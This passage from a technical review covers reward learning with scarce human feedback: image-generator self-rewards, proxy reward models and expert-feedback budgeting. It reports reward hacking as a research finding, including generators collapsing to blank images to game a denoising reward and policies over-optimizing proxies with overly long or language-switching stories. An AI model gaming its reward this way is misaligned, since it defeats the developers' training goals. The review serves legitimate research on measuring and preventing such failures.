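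| Mountains from a train window | 41.2 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 37.5 | 99.5 |

DreamBooth fine-tunes the generator on a few example images, here the rater's four favorites. PickScore was trained on about 584,000 preference pairs, and the generator was trained with it for 50 rounds, compared with eight for HERO. The PickScore-trained generator still did worse than HERO on every prompt, which suggests that a few hundred relevant ratings can be more useful than a huge general set. For the mountain prompt, Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that people usually prefer a landscape without a window in the way, so the general reward conflicted with the prompt.

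The table also shows that simpler methods sometimes did about as well as HERO. Rewriting the mountain prompt raised the success rate to 93.8 percent without any ratings. With different wording, DreamBooth reached 94 percent on the narcissus prompt, higher than HERO's average. HERO's advantage was clearest on the rose and cat prompts, which specify a number, a color or a position.

Its results are also somewhat uncertain. Each person judged 64 final images from the run they had trained, and the success rate for the cat had a standard deviation of 13 points across the three runs.

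HERO needed more ratings to correct deformed hands. With 1,152 ratings, it raised the share of normal hands from 11.9 to 34.2 percent. D3PO had reached 33.3 percent with about 5,000 ratings. Hiranaka and colleagues took the 33.3 percent from the D3PO paper, so different people judged which hands were normal for the two methods.

### Exploring near the original model

A rating is most useful if the developer learns something new from it. *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes SEIKO, which alternates between collecting ratings, fitting a reward model and updating the generator. To seek informative ratings, SEIKO adds an estimate of uncertainty $u$ to the predicted reward $\hat r$, while the pessimistic methods described earlier subtract it.

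Suppose one kind of image has a predicted reward of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.3. SEIKO adds the uncertainty to the prediction, so it scores the second kind higher, 0.8 to 0.65, whereas a pessimistic method would subtract it and score the first higher, 0.55 to 0.2. Adding the uncertainty is reasonable only because people will rate some images of the second kind in the next round, which can reveal a mistake in the prediction.

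To avoid spending ratings on meaningless images, SEIKO penalizes divergence from both the original model and the model from the previous round. With penalties $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the ideal new policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}\ \pi_{\text{previous}}^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\ e^{(\hat r + u)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

An image that the original model would never produce has a probability of zero in this formula, however high its predicted reward.

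Uehara and colleagues tested SEIKO on Stable Diffusion with 15,360 ratings in four rounds. The ratings came from an automatic aesthetic scorer, which rates images from 1 to 10, and the same scorer measured the results:

| Method | Final aesthetic score |
|---|---|
| All ratings collected before training | 7.22 |
| Ratings collected in rounds, without the uncertainty bonus or the penalty on divergence from the previous round | 6.24 |
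| SEIKO, two ways of estimating uncertainty | 7.77 and 8.17 |

Without these additions, collecting ratings in rounds did worse than collecting them all in advance. The experiment shows that SEIKO efficiently finds images that an automatic scorer rates highly, but not that people would like them. In tests by Hong and colleagues, an aesthetic score of this kind was higher for the clean image in only 42 percent of pairs.

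### Do more detailed ratings make up for fewer?

A rater could say whether an image is realistic, distorted or too bright, instead of giving it one overall rating. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such details help a reward model learn from small datasets. The study used about 5,000 images, each with overall ratings from nine people. Other AI models supplied up to 12 detailed scores per image, covering its quality and how well it matched the prompt.

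One reward model learned the overall rating directly, while another first predicted the detailed scores and then combined them into an overall rating. The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better, and it needed fewer labels. When people compared the images that the two models favored, 25.6 percent of votes went to the direct model's choices and 24.9 percent to the detailed model's, with the rest undecided.

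Collins and colleagues then replaced the human rating with an artificial one that depended only on whether an image was realistic, visually compelling and chaotic. Training on those three details now worked better than training on the overall rating. Adding irrelevant details helped little, and training on only the wrong details made the reward model much worse. Detailed labels can therefore help if the developer knows what people's judgments depend on, but developers often collect ratings to find that out.

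Detailed ratings also take longer to give. In the comparison study, people took about 53 seconds on average to make an overall judgment and about 186 seconds in total to judge eight separate qualities, enough time for three or four overall judgments.

The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from detailed human ratings, because the detailed scores came from AI models and may not match what people see. The researchers also didn't fine-tune a generator. ArtifactReward suggests that scoring one well-chosen detail can be valuable when existing rewards don't measure it.

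### From one prompt to general quality

The smallest budgets apply to narrow goals:

| Method | Goal | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | Fewer visible artifacts, alongside another reward | About 200 |
| HERO | One prompt | 512 |
| HERO | Normal hands | 1,152 |
| D3PO | Normal hands | About 5,000 |
| Lee and colleagues | Correct numbers, colors and backgrounds | About 27,000 |
| D3PO | Matching thousands of different prompts | About 40,000 |

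These counts exclude the labels used to train any existing models that a method relies on. They also don't establish the minimum needed for each goal, because the researchers didn't test every method with several different numbers of labels.

Some of what HERO learned carried over to other prompts. One person had favored green mountains and another snowy ones, and both preferences reappeared in images for a related prompt about a hiker. In another test, Hiranaka and colleagues used a single suggestive prompt to train the generator to avoid nudity. On 14 other risky prompts, the share of safe images rose from 57.5 to 87 percent.

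But these tests used both the fine-tuned model and the saved starting noise, so they don't show how much the model itself had learned. The new prompts were also close to the original goal, so the tests give no evidence that ratings of blue roses would improve hands or make portraits more attractive.

Rating 100 prompts separately, at 512 ratings each, would require 51,200 ratings, more than the number of comparisons D3PO used for thousands of prompts. Debiased DPO needs far fewer human comparisons to learn general preferences, but it also relies on pseudo-labels.

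## Can an image generator reward itself?

Two good pictures for the same prompt rarely match, so an image generator has no majority answer to learn from. Researchers have instead tried computing a reward from the generator's own predictions, without any ratings. One method rewards confidence and another rewards uncertainty, and both reportedly led to improvements. A third group found that confidence mostly reflects how plain a picture is, and proposed comparing the generator's predictions with and without the prompt.

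### Recovering added noise

Image generators based on diffusion or flow matching learn by removing noise added to pictures. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (Kim and Cho, 2026) bases a reward on the same task. Its method, SOLACE, adds new noise to an image the model has just generated and rewards the model for correctly predicting that noise.

Let $z$ be the finished image in the compressed form that the model works with, $\epsilon$ the random noise, and $t$ a noise level between 0 and 1. The noisy version is

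$$z_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,\epsilon$$

From $z_t$ and the prompt $c$, the model produces an estimate of $\epsilon$. If $\text{MSE}_t(c)$ is the mean squared error of this estimate over eight noise samples, the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} -\log\left(\text{MSE}_t(c) + \delta\right)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of noise levels and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. At a single noise level, an error of 0.3 gives a reward of 1.20 and an error of 0.2 gives 1.61.

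Kim and Cho expected better images to be easier to denoise. To check this, they compared images from a quick setting with images from two higher-quality settings, which used more denoising steps or classifier-free guidance. Classifier-free guidance, a common technique, exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. The average reward rose with image quality.

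They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, using only this reward. The score on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colors and positions, rose from 0.65 to 0.71. A score for how accurately the model renders requested text rose from 0.61 to 0.67. Scores from reward models trained on human preferences changed little. PickScore went from 22.34 to 22.41 and HPSv2.1 from 0.279 to 0.278.

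Human ratings were more favorable. In a user study with 40 participants and about 3,600 responses, people judged SOLACE's images more realistic and appealing than the original model's in 59 percent of comparisons on one set of prompts and 51 percent on another. The other responses were ties or votes for the original model.

### Blank images

The generator can earn a high reward by producing blank images, because noise is easy to recognize on a blank background. When Kim and Cho trained on all the denoising steps, the reward rose sharply and the generator produced blank or textureless images. The same thing happened when they generated the training images without guidance. A KL penalty alone didn't prevent it.

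They solved this by training only on the last 60 percent of the steps. This probably helps because the early steps determine the composition, so changes to the later ones are less likely to leave the picture empty.

Even with this restriction, training remained sensitive to its settings. Groups of 16 images per prompt worked best. With groups of 32, GenEval fell to 0.61 and text rendering to 0.51, both below the untrained model's scores. Kim and Cho attribute this to having fewer different prompts in each batch.

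### Rewarding uncertainty instead

Janus-Pro generates a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text. Researchers can therefore measure its self-certainty, the confidence measure that Intuitor rewards in language models. Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, reward the opposite:

$$r = -\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's predicted distribution for token $i$, and $U$ is the uniform distribution. The reward is highest when the model assigns substantial probability to many different tokens.

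They got the idea from watching how certainty changed during ordinary training. A small Qwen model became more certain when they trained it on math problems with known answers, but Janus-Pro became less certain about image tokens when they trained it with a combination of four external image rewards. Highly certain image models tended to draw plain, uniform pictures, while less certain ones added more detail.

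In these experiments, Janus-Pro wrote a description of the picture before drawing it, and IRIS rewarded uncertainty in both. When Chen and colleagues rewarded high certainty for the image tokens instead, results quickly got worse. Rewarding uncertainty only in the image tokens worked about as well as IRIS at first, but results got worse after 200 steps.

The table compares IRIS with single external rewards on WISE, a test of prompts that require knowledge of the world:

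| Training reward | 1-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.469 |
| HPSv2, learned from human preferences | 0.359 | 0.451 |
| Object detector | 0.329 | 0.469 |
| Model that checks the match with the prompt | 0.370 | 0.485 |
| IRIS | 0.376 | 0.471 |

The abstract's claim that IRIS is better than individual external rewards holds only for the smaller model. On the larger one, IRIS gave barely better results than no fine-tuning, and worse results than the reward model that checks whether images match the prompt.

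The uncertainty reward also has a degenerate optimum, since completely random tokens would score highest. When Chen and colleagues maximized the reward directly by gradient descent, the model produced meaningless images after a few hundred steps. They argue that GRPO is safer because it reinforces only the least certain of the images the model already produces. This slows the drift toward randomness but doesn't remove the incentive. The main results stop at step 800.

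### Confidence within a single prompt

GRPO compares each image only with other images for the same prompt, so a reward is useful only if it can rank images within such a group. The comparison of sampling settings that motivated SOLACE doesn't test this. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) tested it in *CANDOR* with 16 images per test prompt, all from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They judged correctness with the standard GenEval and text-rendering checks, and measured complexity by the size of each image's PNG file, since plain images compress better.

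Within a group, the SOLACE signal had a correlation of −0.75 with complexity on GenEval prompts and −0.74 on text prompts. When one image was more correct than another, the signal ranked it higher only 48 percent of the time on GenEval and 51 percent on text, which is about chance. The prompt hardly affected the signal. When the researchers recalculated the scores with an empty prompt, the new scores had a correlation of 0.999 with the old ones.

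Reversing the reward wouldn't solve the problem, because it would favor complex images. Choosing by file size alone picked the more correct image 53 percent of the time on GenEval and 50 percent on text. These results suggest that a picture's plainness or detail is a poor guide to whether it matches its prompt. They don't refute IRIS, which measures confidence differently and in another kind of model.

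### Subtracting what the prompt doesn't explain

A busy background makes an image harder to denoise whether or not the model knows the prompt. A correct object should be easier to denoise mainly when the model does know it. CANDOR therefore rewards the difference that the prompt makes:

$$D = \log \text{MSE}(\varnothing) - \log \text{MSE}(c)$$

where $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt and both errors use the same noisy image. Models that support classifier-free guidance can already make predictions for an empty prompt, so CANDOR needs no second model, although it doubles the number of predictions.

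Suppose the prompt asks for a red cup, and the model produces three images:

| Image | Error without prompt | Error with prompt | SOLACE reward | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup, detailed background | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.14 | 0.22 |
| Red cup, plain background | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.83 | 0.22 |
| No cup, plain background | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.66 | 0.05 |

SOLACE ranks the plain image with no cup above the detailed image with the right cup. The plain background in the second image halves both errors, so its effect cancels in $D$, which ranks both images with a cup above the one without.

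The cancellation is exact only when the background multiplies both errors by the same factor. If a busier background instead added 0.2 to both errors of the second image, they would become 0.40 and 0.36, and $D$ would fall to 0.11. In practice the correction works fairly well, with a correlation between $D$ and complexity of 0.12 on GenEval prompts and 0.11 on text prompts.

Real differences are much smaller than the one in this example. On one set of the original model's images, the average log error was −0.983 without the prompt and −1.004 with it, so the prompt reduced the error by only about 2 percent. Differences in complexity can easily hide an effect of that size.

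$D$ ranked the more correct image higher in 60 percent of pairs on GenEval and 63 percent on text. As with majority votes, errors that differ from prompt to prompt tend to cancel across a batch, but a preference for plain images builds up.

### Training on the two signals

Lee and colleagues then trained the same base model with CANDOR as the only reward. They also tested the published SOLACE model and trained a new one on the SOLACE signal with their own setup:

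| Measured by | Model | GenEval | Text rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Cho | Original | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Kim and Cho | SOLACE | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Lee and colleagues | Original | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Lee and colleagues | SOLACE, published model | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Lee and colleagues | New model trained on the SOLACE signal | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Lee and colleagues | CANDOR | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The improvement in text rendering is CANDOR's clearest result. Stronger guidance didn't reproduce it, since the original model reached at most 0.644 across the five guidance strengths Lee and colleagues tried. The GenEval gain is less certain, because CANDOR's score ranged from 0.703 to 0.715 across three checkpoints and the original model reached 0.690 with its best guidance setting.

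A policy could also raise $D$ by getting worse at denoising without the prompt. Lee and colleagues found no sign of this. The trained model's error with an empty prompt was slightly lower than the original model's.

### Why SOLACE's results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements, because the two groups obtained different scores for the same original model. On GenEval, their scores differ by 0.04 for the original model but only 0.02 for SOLACE, so most of the missing gain is due to the higher starting score. On text rendering, their scores differ more for SOLACE than for the original model.

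Guidance strength may explain some of this. When Lee and colleagues raised it from 4.5 to 7.0, the original model's GenEval score rose from 0.671 to 0.687 and its text score from 0.577 to 0.626. Kim and Cho report testing at 7.0 in their main text but at 4.5 in a list of settings.

The failure of the new model is harder to explain, because Lee and colleagues followed the training settings Kim and Cho had reported. One difference is that Kim and Cho added the same noise samples to every image in a group, whereas Lee and colleagues drew new ones for each image. The new model's image files were 36 to 46 percent smaller than the original model's, so it had drifted toward plain pictures, a milder version of the collapse Kim and Cho saw. SOLACE's sensitivity to group size suggests that a small change, or bad luck in a single run, could cause this. Repeating both versions with several random seeds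 would show how often it happens.

The evidence supports CANDOR's criticism of the signal more strongly than it supports CANDOR as a general method. The within-group analysis covers many prompts and gives nearly the same result on two tasks, but the training results come from one base model.

### Reading the prompt back from the image

Some newer models can describe images as well as generate them, which makes another kind of self-reward possible. In *Read It Back*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show the model its finished image and calculate how probable the model finds the original prompt as a description of that image. The reward is the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens.

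This reward doesn't need CANDOR's correction. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\text{image} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{image}) = \log p(\text{prompt} \mid \text{image}) - \log p(\text{prompt})$$

The $\log p(\text{prompt})$ term on the right is the same for every image in a group, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average. The $\log p(\text{image})$ term on the left varies between images and depends heavily on their complexity. SOLACE leaves this term out, while CANDOR roughly subtracts it. Lee and colleagues treat the connection only as motivation, because denoising errors give bounds on these probabilities, not exact values.

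Huang and colleagues trained a generator called BAGEL this way. Its GenEval score rose by 5.5 points when it did the reading itself, compared with 4.3 points when a separate 30-billion-parameter model did the reading. Larger outside models, with up to 235 billion parameters, did not reliably do better. The researchers suggest that BAGEL's reading and drawing abilities suit each other because they come from the same training.

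*Learning to Generate via Understanding* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward, the geometric mean of the prompt's token probabilities. This reward raised the GenEval score of X-Omni, another such model, from 0.68 to 0.81.

### Preference pairs from altered prompts

Developers can also create preference pairs without anyone judging images, by changing the prompt. Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, start with an image and an accurate caption. A language model makes the caption wrong, for example by replacing "inside" with "outside" or changing the number of trees. Training then applies the DPO loss to one image $x$ with two captions, the correct one $c_w$ and the altered one $c_l$:

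$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(x \mid c_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(x \mid c_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c_l)}\right)$$

As in ordinary DPO, the model can keep lowering this loss by making the image less likely under the wrong caption. Image quality began to decline after several steps, so the researchers limited the wrong-caption term.

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a million captioned images and then applied the method. On one set of prompts, PickScore scored the resulting image higher than the original model's 74.6 percent of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning had already reached 69.1 percent, so the altered captions contributed only a small part of the gain.

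Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, degrade the prompt instead of contradicting it. Their method, DDSPO, randomly deletes 40 to 70 percent of the prompt's tokens. At every denoising step, the original model makes one prediction from the full prompt and another from the degraded one. The model being trained learns to stay close to the first prediction and away from the second.

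DDSPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.425 to 0.505. Ordinary DPO for diffusion models, trained on images from the same full and damaged prompts, reached 0.484. But FID worsened from 13.1 to 16.4 with DDSPO and to 18.0 with DPO. Kim and colleagues attribute part of this to differences between the training prompts and the test images.

Both methods rely on the assumption that changing the prompt produces a worse match. That is usually safe for objects and counts, but it gives the model no information about which of two accurate pictures people would prefer. To make pictures more attractive, Kim and colleagues had a language model write less aesthetic versions of the prompts, so the training signal depended on that model's standard of beauty.

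### How much do external rewards add?

Lee and colleagues also tested published models that other researchers had trained from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with external rewards:

| Training reward | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.63 | 22.37 | 0.91 |
| CANDOR | 0.71 | 0.70 | 22.56 | 1.09 |
| GenEval's object checks | 0.94 | 0.71 | 22.53 | 1.12 |
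| Text-recognition software | 0.70 | 0.92 | 22.45 | 0.99 |
| PickScore | 0.75 | 0.73 | 23.47 | 1.31 |

External rewards produced far larger gains than CANDOR on the qualities they measured. CANDOR improved GenEval scores less than a tenth as much as the object checker did, and text rendering about a quarter as much as the text software did. Neither of these two rewards needs new human ratings, because the prompt supplies the correct answer. The PickScore-trained model beat CANDOR on every measure in the table, but PickScore relied on hundreds of thousands of human comparisons.

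CANDOR can also be used after training on an external reward. Applied to the model trained on PickScore, it raised text rendering to 0.76 and PickScore to 23.55 but lowered GenEval to 0.74. Applied to the model trained on GenEval's checks, it raised ImageReward from 1.12 to 1.28 but lowered GenEval from 0.94 to 0.92.

The methods that alter prompts come closer to matching human supervision. DDSPO raised SDXL's GenEval score from 0.523 to 0.605, compared with 0.611 and 0.590 for two methods that relied on human annotations or reward models. For attractiveness, it raised SDXL's PickScore from 22.27 to 22.70 without human preferences, and to 22.71 when it learned from human-labeled pairs. The human labels made a larger difference on HPSv2, where DDSPO scored 29.09 with them and 28.78 without.

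The comparison for altered captions is less favorable. Cheng Xian and colleagues repeated their training using only the image that people had preferred in each Pick-a-Pic pair. The resulting model's images had higher HPSv2 scores than the original model's on 70 percent of one set of prompts, compared with 86 percent for simple imitation of the preferred images. The method also used human choices here, although it did not use the rejected images.

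Most of the general quality scores in these experiments, including PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, come from models trained on human preferences. Training without labels can therefore still depend on labels indirectly, especially when developers use these scores to choose a group size, a set of prompts or a stopping point. The scores can also fail to reflect differences that people notice. PickScore and HPSv2.1 barely changed after SOLACE training, but participants in the user study, which used different prompts, clearly preferred the trained model.

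## When should scarce expert feedback be collected during training?

Experts give the most reliable judgments on tasks that no program can check, such as writing a story or planning an experiment, but they can review only a small fraction of a model's outputs. A developer can collect all the reviews before training or save some for later, when the outputs have changed. Saving some gave better results in most experiments, but detecting when the proxy for expert judgment has stopped working can then use up a large share of the reviews.

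### Why labels go stale

The reward model learns from comparisons of the starting model's outputs. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score kinds of text that were rare or absent in those comparisons.

Suppose people prefer summaries of about 100 words, and the starting model writes summaries of 20 to 80 words. Within that range, people prefer longer summaries, so a simple reward model learns to reward length. When the policy starts writing 200-word summaries, the reward model scores them even higher. Another million comparisons of the original summaries would not correct this error, because longer summaries are better throughout the original range.

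Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a reward model of limited capacity can't match people's judgments on every output, so training fits it to the outputs in the data. Even with unlimited comparisons, the reward model that best fits the starting model's outputs is usually not the one that best fits the trained policy's outputs.

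### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues collect no new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving each pair the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

so that pairs the current policy is more likely to write count for more. Xia and colleagues used the same ratio to correct for comparisons of an older model's outputs. In the summary example, the 80-word summaries would gain weight. But none of the old summaries is longer than that, so no reweighting could reveal that people dislike 200-word ones.

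In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled about 278,000 pairs. The researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and, each time, began measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one. These are the win rates against reference answers, in percent, as judged by the gold model:

| Model and task | Standard training | Two retrainings |
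|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1 | 69.5 |

Much of the gain seems to come from the change to the KL penalty. In a separate test on summaries, standard training scored 59.6 percent, moving the penalty's reference point raised this to 67.5, and the full method reached 71.7. Raw weights vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001. This made them nearly equal, since a pair a billion times less likely under the current policy keeps 98 percent of its weight. The researchers didn't test a reward model retrained with equal weights, which might have helped simply because its chance errors would differ from those of the first model.

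The method adds only about 19 percent to the training time. With smaller sets of comparisons, it still improved on standard training, but DPO outperformed both when labels were scarce.

### Collecting new labels in rounds

Fresh labels can supply information that the old ones lack. Ziegler and colleagues found that collecting labels during training improved summarization but not stylistic text continuation.

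*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeated feedback collection with a gold model as the labeler. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model compared its answers, and a new reward model was trained on the comparisons. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, although most methods improved little after the third round.

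Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest 1,000 also prevented the collapse, so the benefit didn't come only from having more data. The experiment doesn't include a run with all 4,000 comparisons collected at the start, so it doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

Asghari and colleagues compared collecting simulated choices all before training, in blocks of 25,600 during training, and continuously in batches of 64. Both ways of collecting during training beat collecting everything beforehand. The tenfold reduction in labels described earlier came from combining continuous collection with a method for choosing informative pairs. Continuous training was unstable, and performance collapsed until the researchers added a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal.

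### Training on a proxy and correcting it

Tens of thousands of comparisons are too many when each judgment takes an expert a long time. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, try to get more from each judgment by using written critiques. Their basic loop has four steps:

1. Train the policy on a proxy reward.
2. Stop when the expert's scores begin to fall.
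3. Collect the expert's critiques and scores of the policy's current outputs.
4. Use them to update the proxy, then resume training.

They tested it on two tasks, with a stronger language model in the role of the expert:

| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Output | A 1,000-word story on a suggested topic | A 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment in an AI alignment project |
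| Training prompts | 500 | About 300 |
| Gain from training on the expert's own scores | 39 points | 18 points |

The expert writes a detailed critique of each output and then scores it from 0 to 100. The proxy is the same model as the policy, instructed to grade.

The last row of the table sets the standard for the other methods. Training directly on the expert's scores used on the order of 100,000 expert samples, far more than people could supply. Ye and Benton measure how much of that improvement a cheaper method achieves, which they call the performance gap recovered:

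$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{direct}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

where $S$ is the average expert score. A method that raises story scores by 20 points recovers 20/39, or 51 percent. The main results were:

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected proxy | 8% | 39% |
| Better task instructions, no training | 0% | 25% |
| Proxy corrected through its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
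| Fine-tuned proxy, smaller budgets | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy, largest budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Even the uncorrected proxy relied on some expert scores, which Ye and Benton used to find the best stopping point.

Ye and Benton also tried correcting the proxy through its prompt. They showed the expert model ten outputs with the expert's and the proxy's grades, and had it write a scoring rubric for the proxy. They generated 10 or 20 rubrics this way and combined the three that agreed best with the expert. For stories, corrections after the first added little, and the proxy was soon giving nearly every story a top score, which leaves GRPO with almost no signal. For research plans, the proxy did no better with the rubrics than without them. Haiku was already a fairly good grader, and Ye and Benton suggest that more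 capable models may benefit less from explicit grading instructions.

Fine-tuning instead trains the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. With only a few samples, this made the story proxy agree less with the expert than before, so the researchers began with a large batch and added half as many samples at each update:

| Task | First batch | Each update | Steps between updates | Gap recovered |
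|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Research plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |
| Research plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |

Tripling the smallest story budget made little difference. Ye and Benton blame the shortfall mainly on unstable training in later rounds, which better settings might have prevented. They ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between methods mean little.

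### Written critiques and bare scores

Ye and Benton also trained a story proxy on the expert's scores alone, using as many samples as the largest budget allowed. The policy over-optimized this proxy within 200 steps in every round. But at the smallest budget, a proxy trained on critiques alone recovered about 80 percent of the gap, the same as one trained on both critiques and scores.

This may be because a critique identifies a story's actual fault, such as a weak ending or clichéd prose, while a score of 55 does not. A proxy can match such scores using any feature that happens to accompany good stories, and the policy can then exaggerate that feature.

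But the proxies also differed in how they graded. The score-only proxy produced a number directly, while the others wrote a critique first, and some of their advantage may come from this extra reasoning.

Better evidence on this point comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, who used critiques written by people. They trained AI judges to discuss two responses and pick the better one. Some judges earned a reward only for the correct choice, while others earned

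$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the choice is right and the critique matches the person's main points} \\ 1 & \text{if only the choice is right} \end{cases}$$

All the judges wrote critiques, so only the training signal differed. After about 70 steps, the judges trained with the bonus were consistently more accurate. With only two options, a judge can often choose correctly for a bad reason. The researchers found that existing judges based 20 to 30 percent of their correct choices on flawed critiques.

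Another model decided whether the critiques matched. The model used for training was right on 86 percent of 49 hand-labeled examples. To reduce the number of human critiques needed, the researchers also trained a model to predict this reward for pairs that had no critique. They had to keep updating this predictor as the judge changed, because its training data also became outdated. *EnGRICH* (2026) similarly turns human critiques into criteria that can be reused on pairs with only a preference label.

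### Why over-optimization is hard to reverse

Correcting the proxy doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already over-optimized it. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimized, and its average gold reward then never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted from the original model kept improving. They attribute the failure to recover to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs.

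Ye and Benton also found that over-optimization was hard to undo and that the proxy became harder to correct. After 350 training steps on stories, new rubrics based on fresh feedback generally agreed with the expert less than the first rubrics had at the start of training.

A developer who has trained a policy too long can discard it and keep the improved proxy. When Ye and Benton restarted story training from the original model, proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the first-round proxy, which was trained only on the starting model's stories, did not. The later proxies had more labels and fresher ones, and both differences may have contributed. Restarting takes more computation but no more expert time for training the proxy.

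### Dividing a fixed budget

The prompt-based method used most of its expert samples to choose rubrics and detect over-optimization. Ranking the rubrics took ten graded outputs per rubric, for a total of 800 samples for stories and 960 for research plans. Checking whether the expert's scores had fallen took another 100 samples every 50 training steps, so a 500-step run would use 1,000 samples on checks. Ye and Benton saved the checked outputs for later rounds, which made up for part of this use.

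Smaller checks would save labels but might miss a decline. Suppose expert scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across outputs. The difference between two averages of 100 outputs each then has a standard error of 2.1 points. With 25 outputs in each average, the standard error is 4.2 points, nearly a quarter of the 18-point gap for research plans.

Ye and Benton looked for a way to predict the decline without running the training. If one update changes each output's probability in proportion to its proxy advantage, with step size $\eta$, the average expert score changes by

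$$\Delta \approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{proxy}}\right]$$

This is positive whenever the expert's scores and the proxy's advantages are positively correlated for the same prompt. The correlation was useful for choosing between similar proxies, but it didn't reliably predict over-optimization. Expert scores sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive, partly because failures could be sudden, as when stories became extremely long or switched languages. Measuring the correlation precisely also took about 1,000 expert samples, the same number used for ten checks.

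Fine-tuned proxies were more robust, so Ye and Benton updated them on a fixed schedule instead of using checks to decide when to update. This left nearly all the labels for training the proxy.

These results suggest dividing expert reviews differently depending on how many are available. With 6,000 reviews, a developer could use about 3,000 to train the first proxy and about 1,500 for each of two updates, holding back a few hundred of the 6,000 for a final test because reviews that trained the proxy can't test it independently. With only 1,000 reviews, fine-tuning the proxy might make it worse. If the proxy model already grades well, as Haiku did, it may be best to leave it unchanged and use the reviews to check when training should stop.

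### Choosing which outputs to review

An expert's time might go further on outputs that confuse the proxy. Ye and Benton compared three ways of choosing story samples for the prompt-based method, from a pool of about 100:

- Random choice.
- Uncertainty: the proxy grades each story ten times, and the expert reviews those whose grades vary most relative to their average.
- Disagreement: the expert reviews those where the proxy's advantage differs most from the expert's. This requires expert scores for the whole pool, so it saves no scoring.

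Neither alternative produced rubrics that agreed better with the expert. Agreement varied more between two rubrics written from the same stories than between the averages for the three selection methods, so the choice of stories mattered less than variation in how the rubrics were written. The test didn't cover fine-tuned proxies, which learn from thousands of samples and might benefit more from careful selection.

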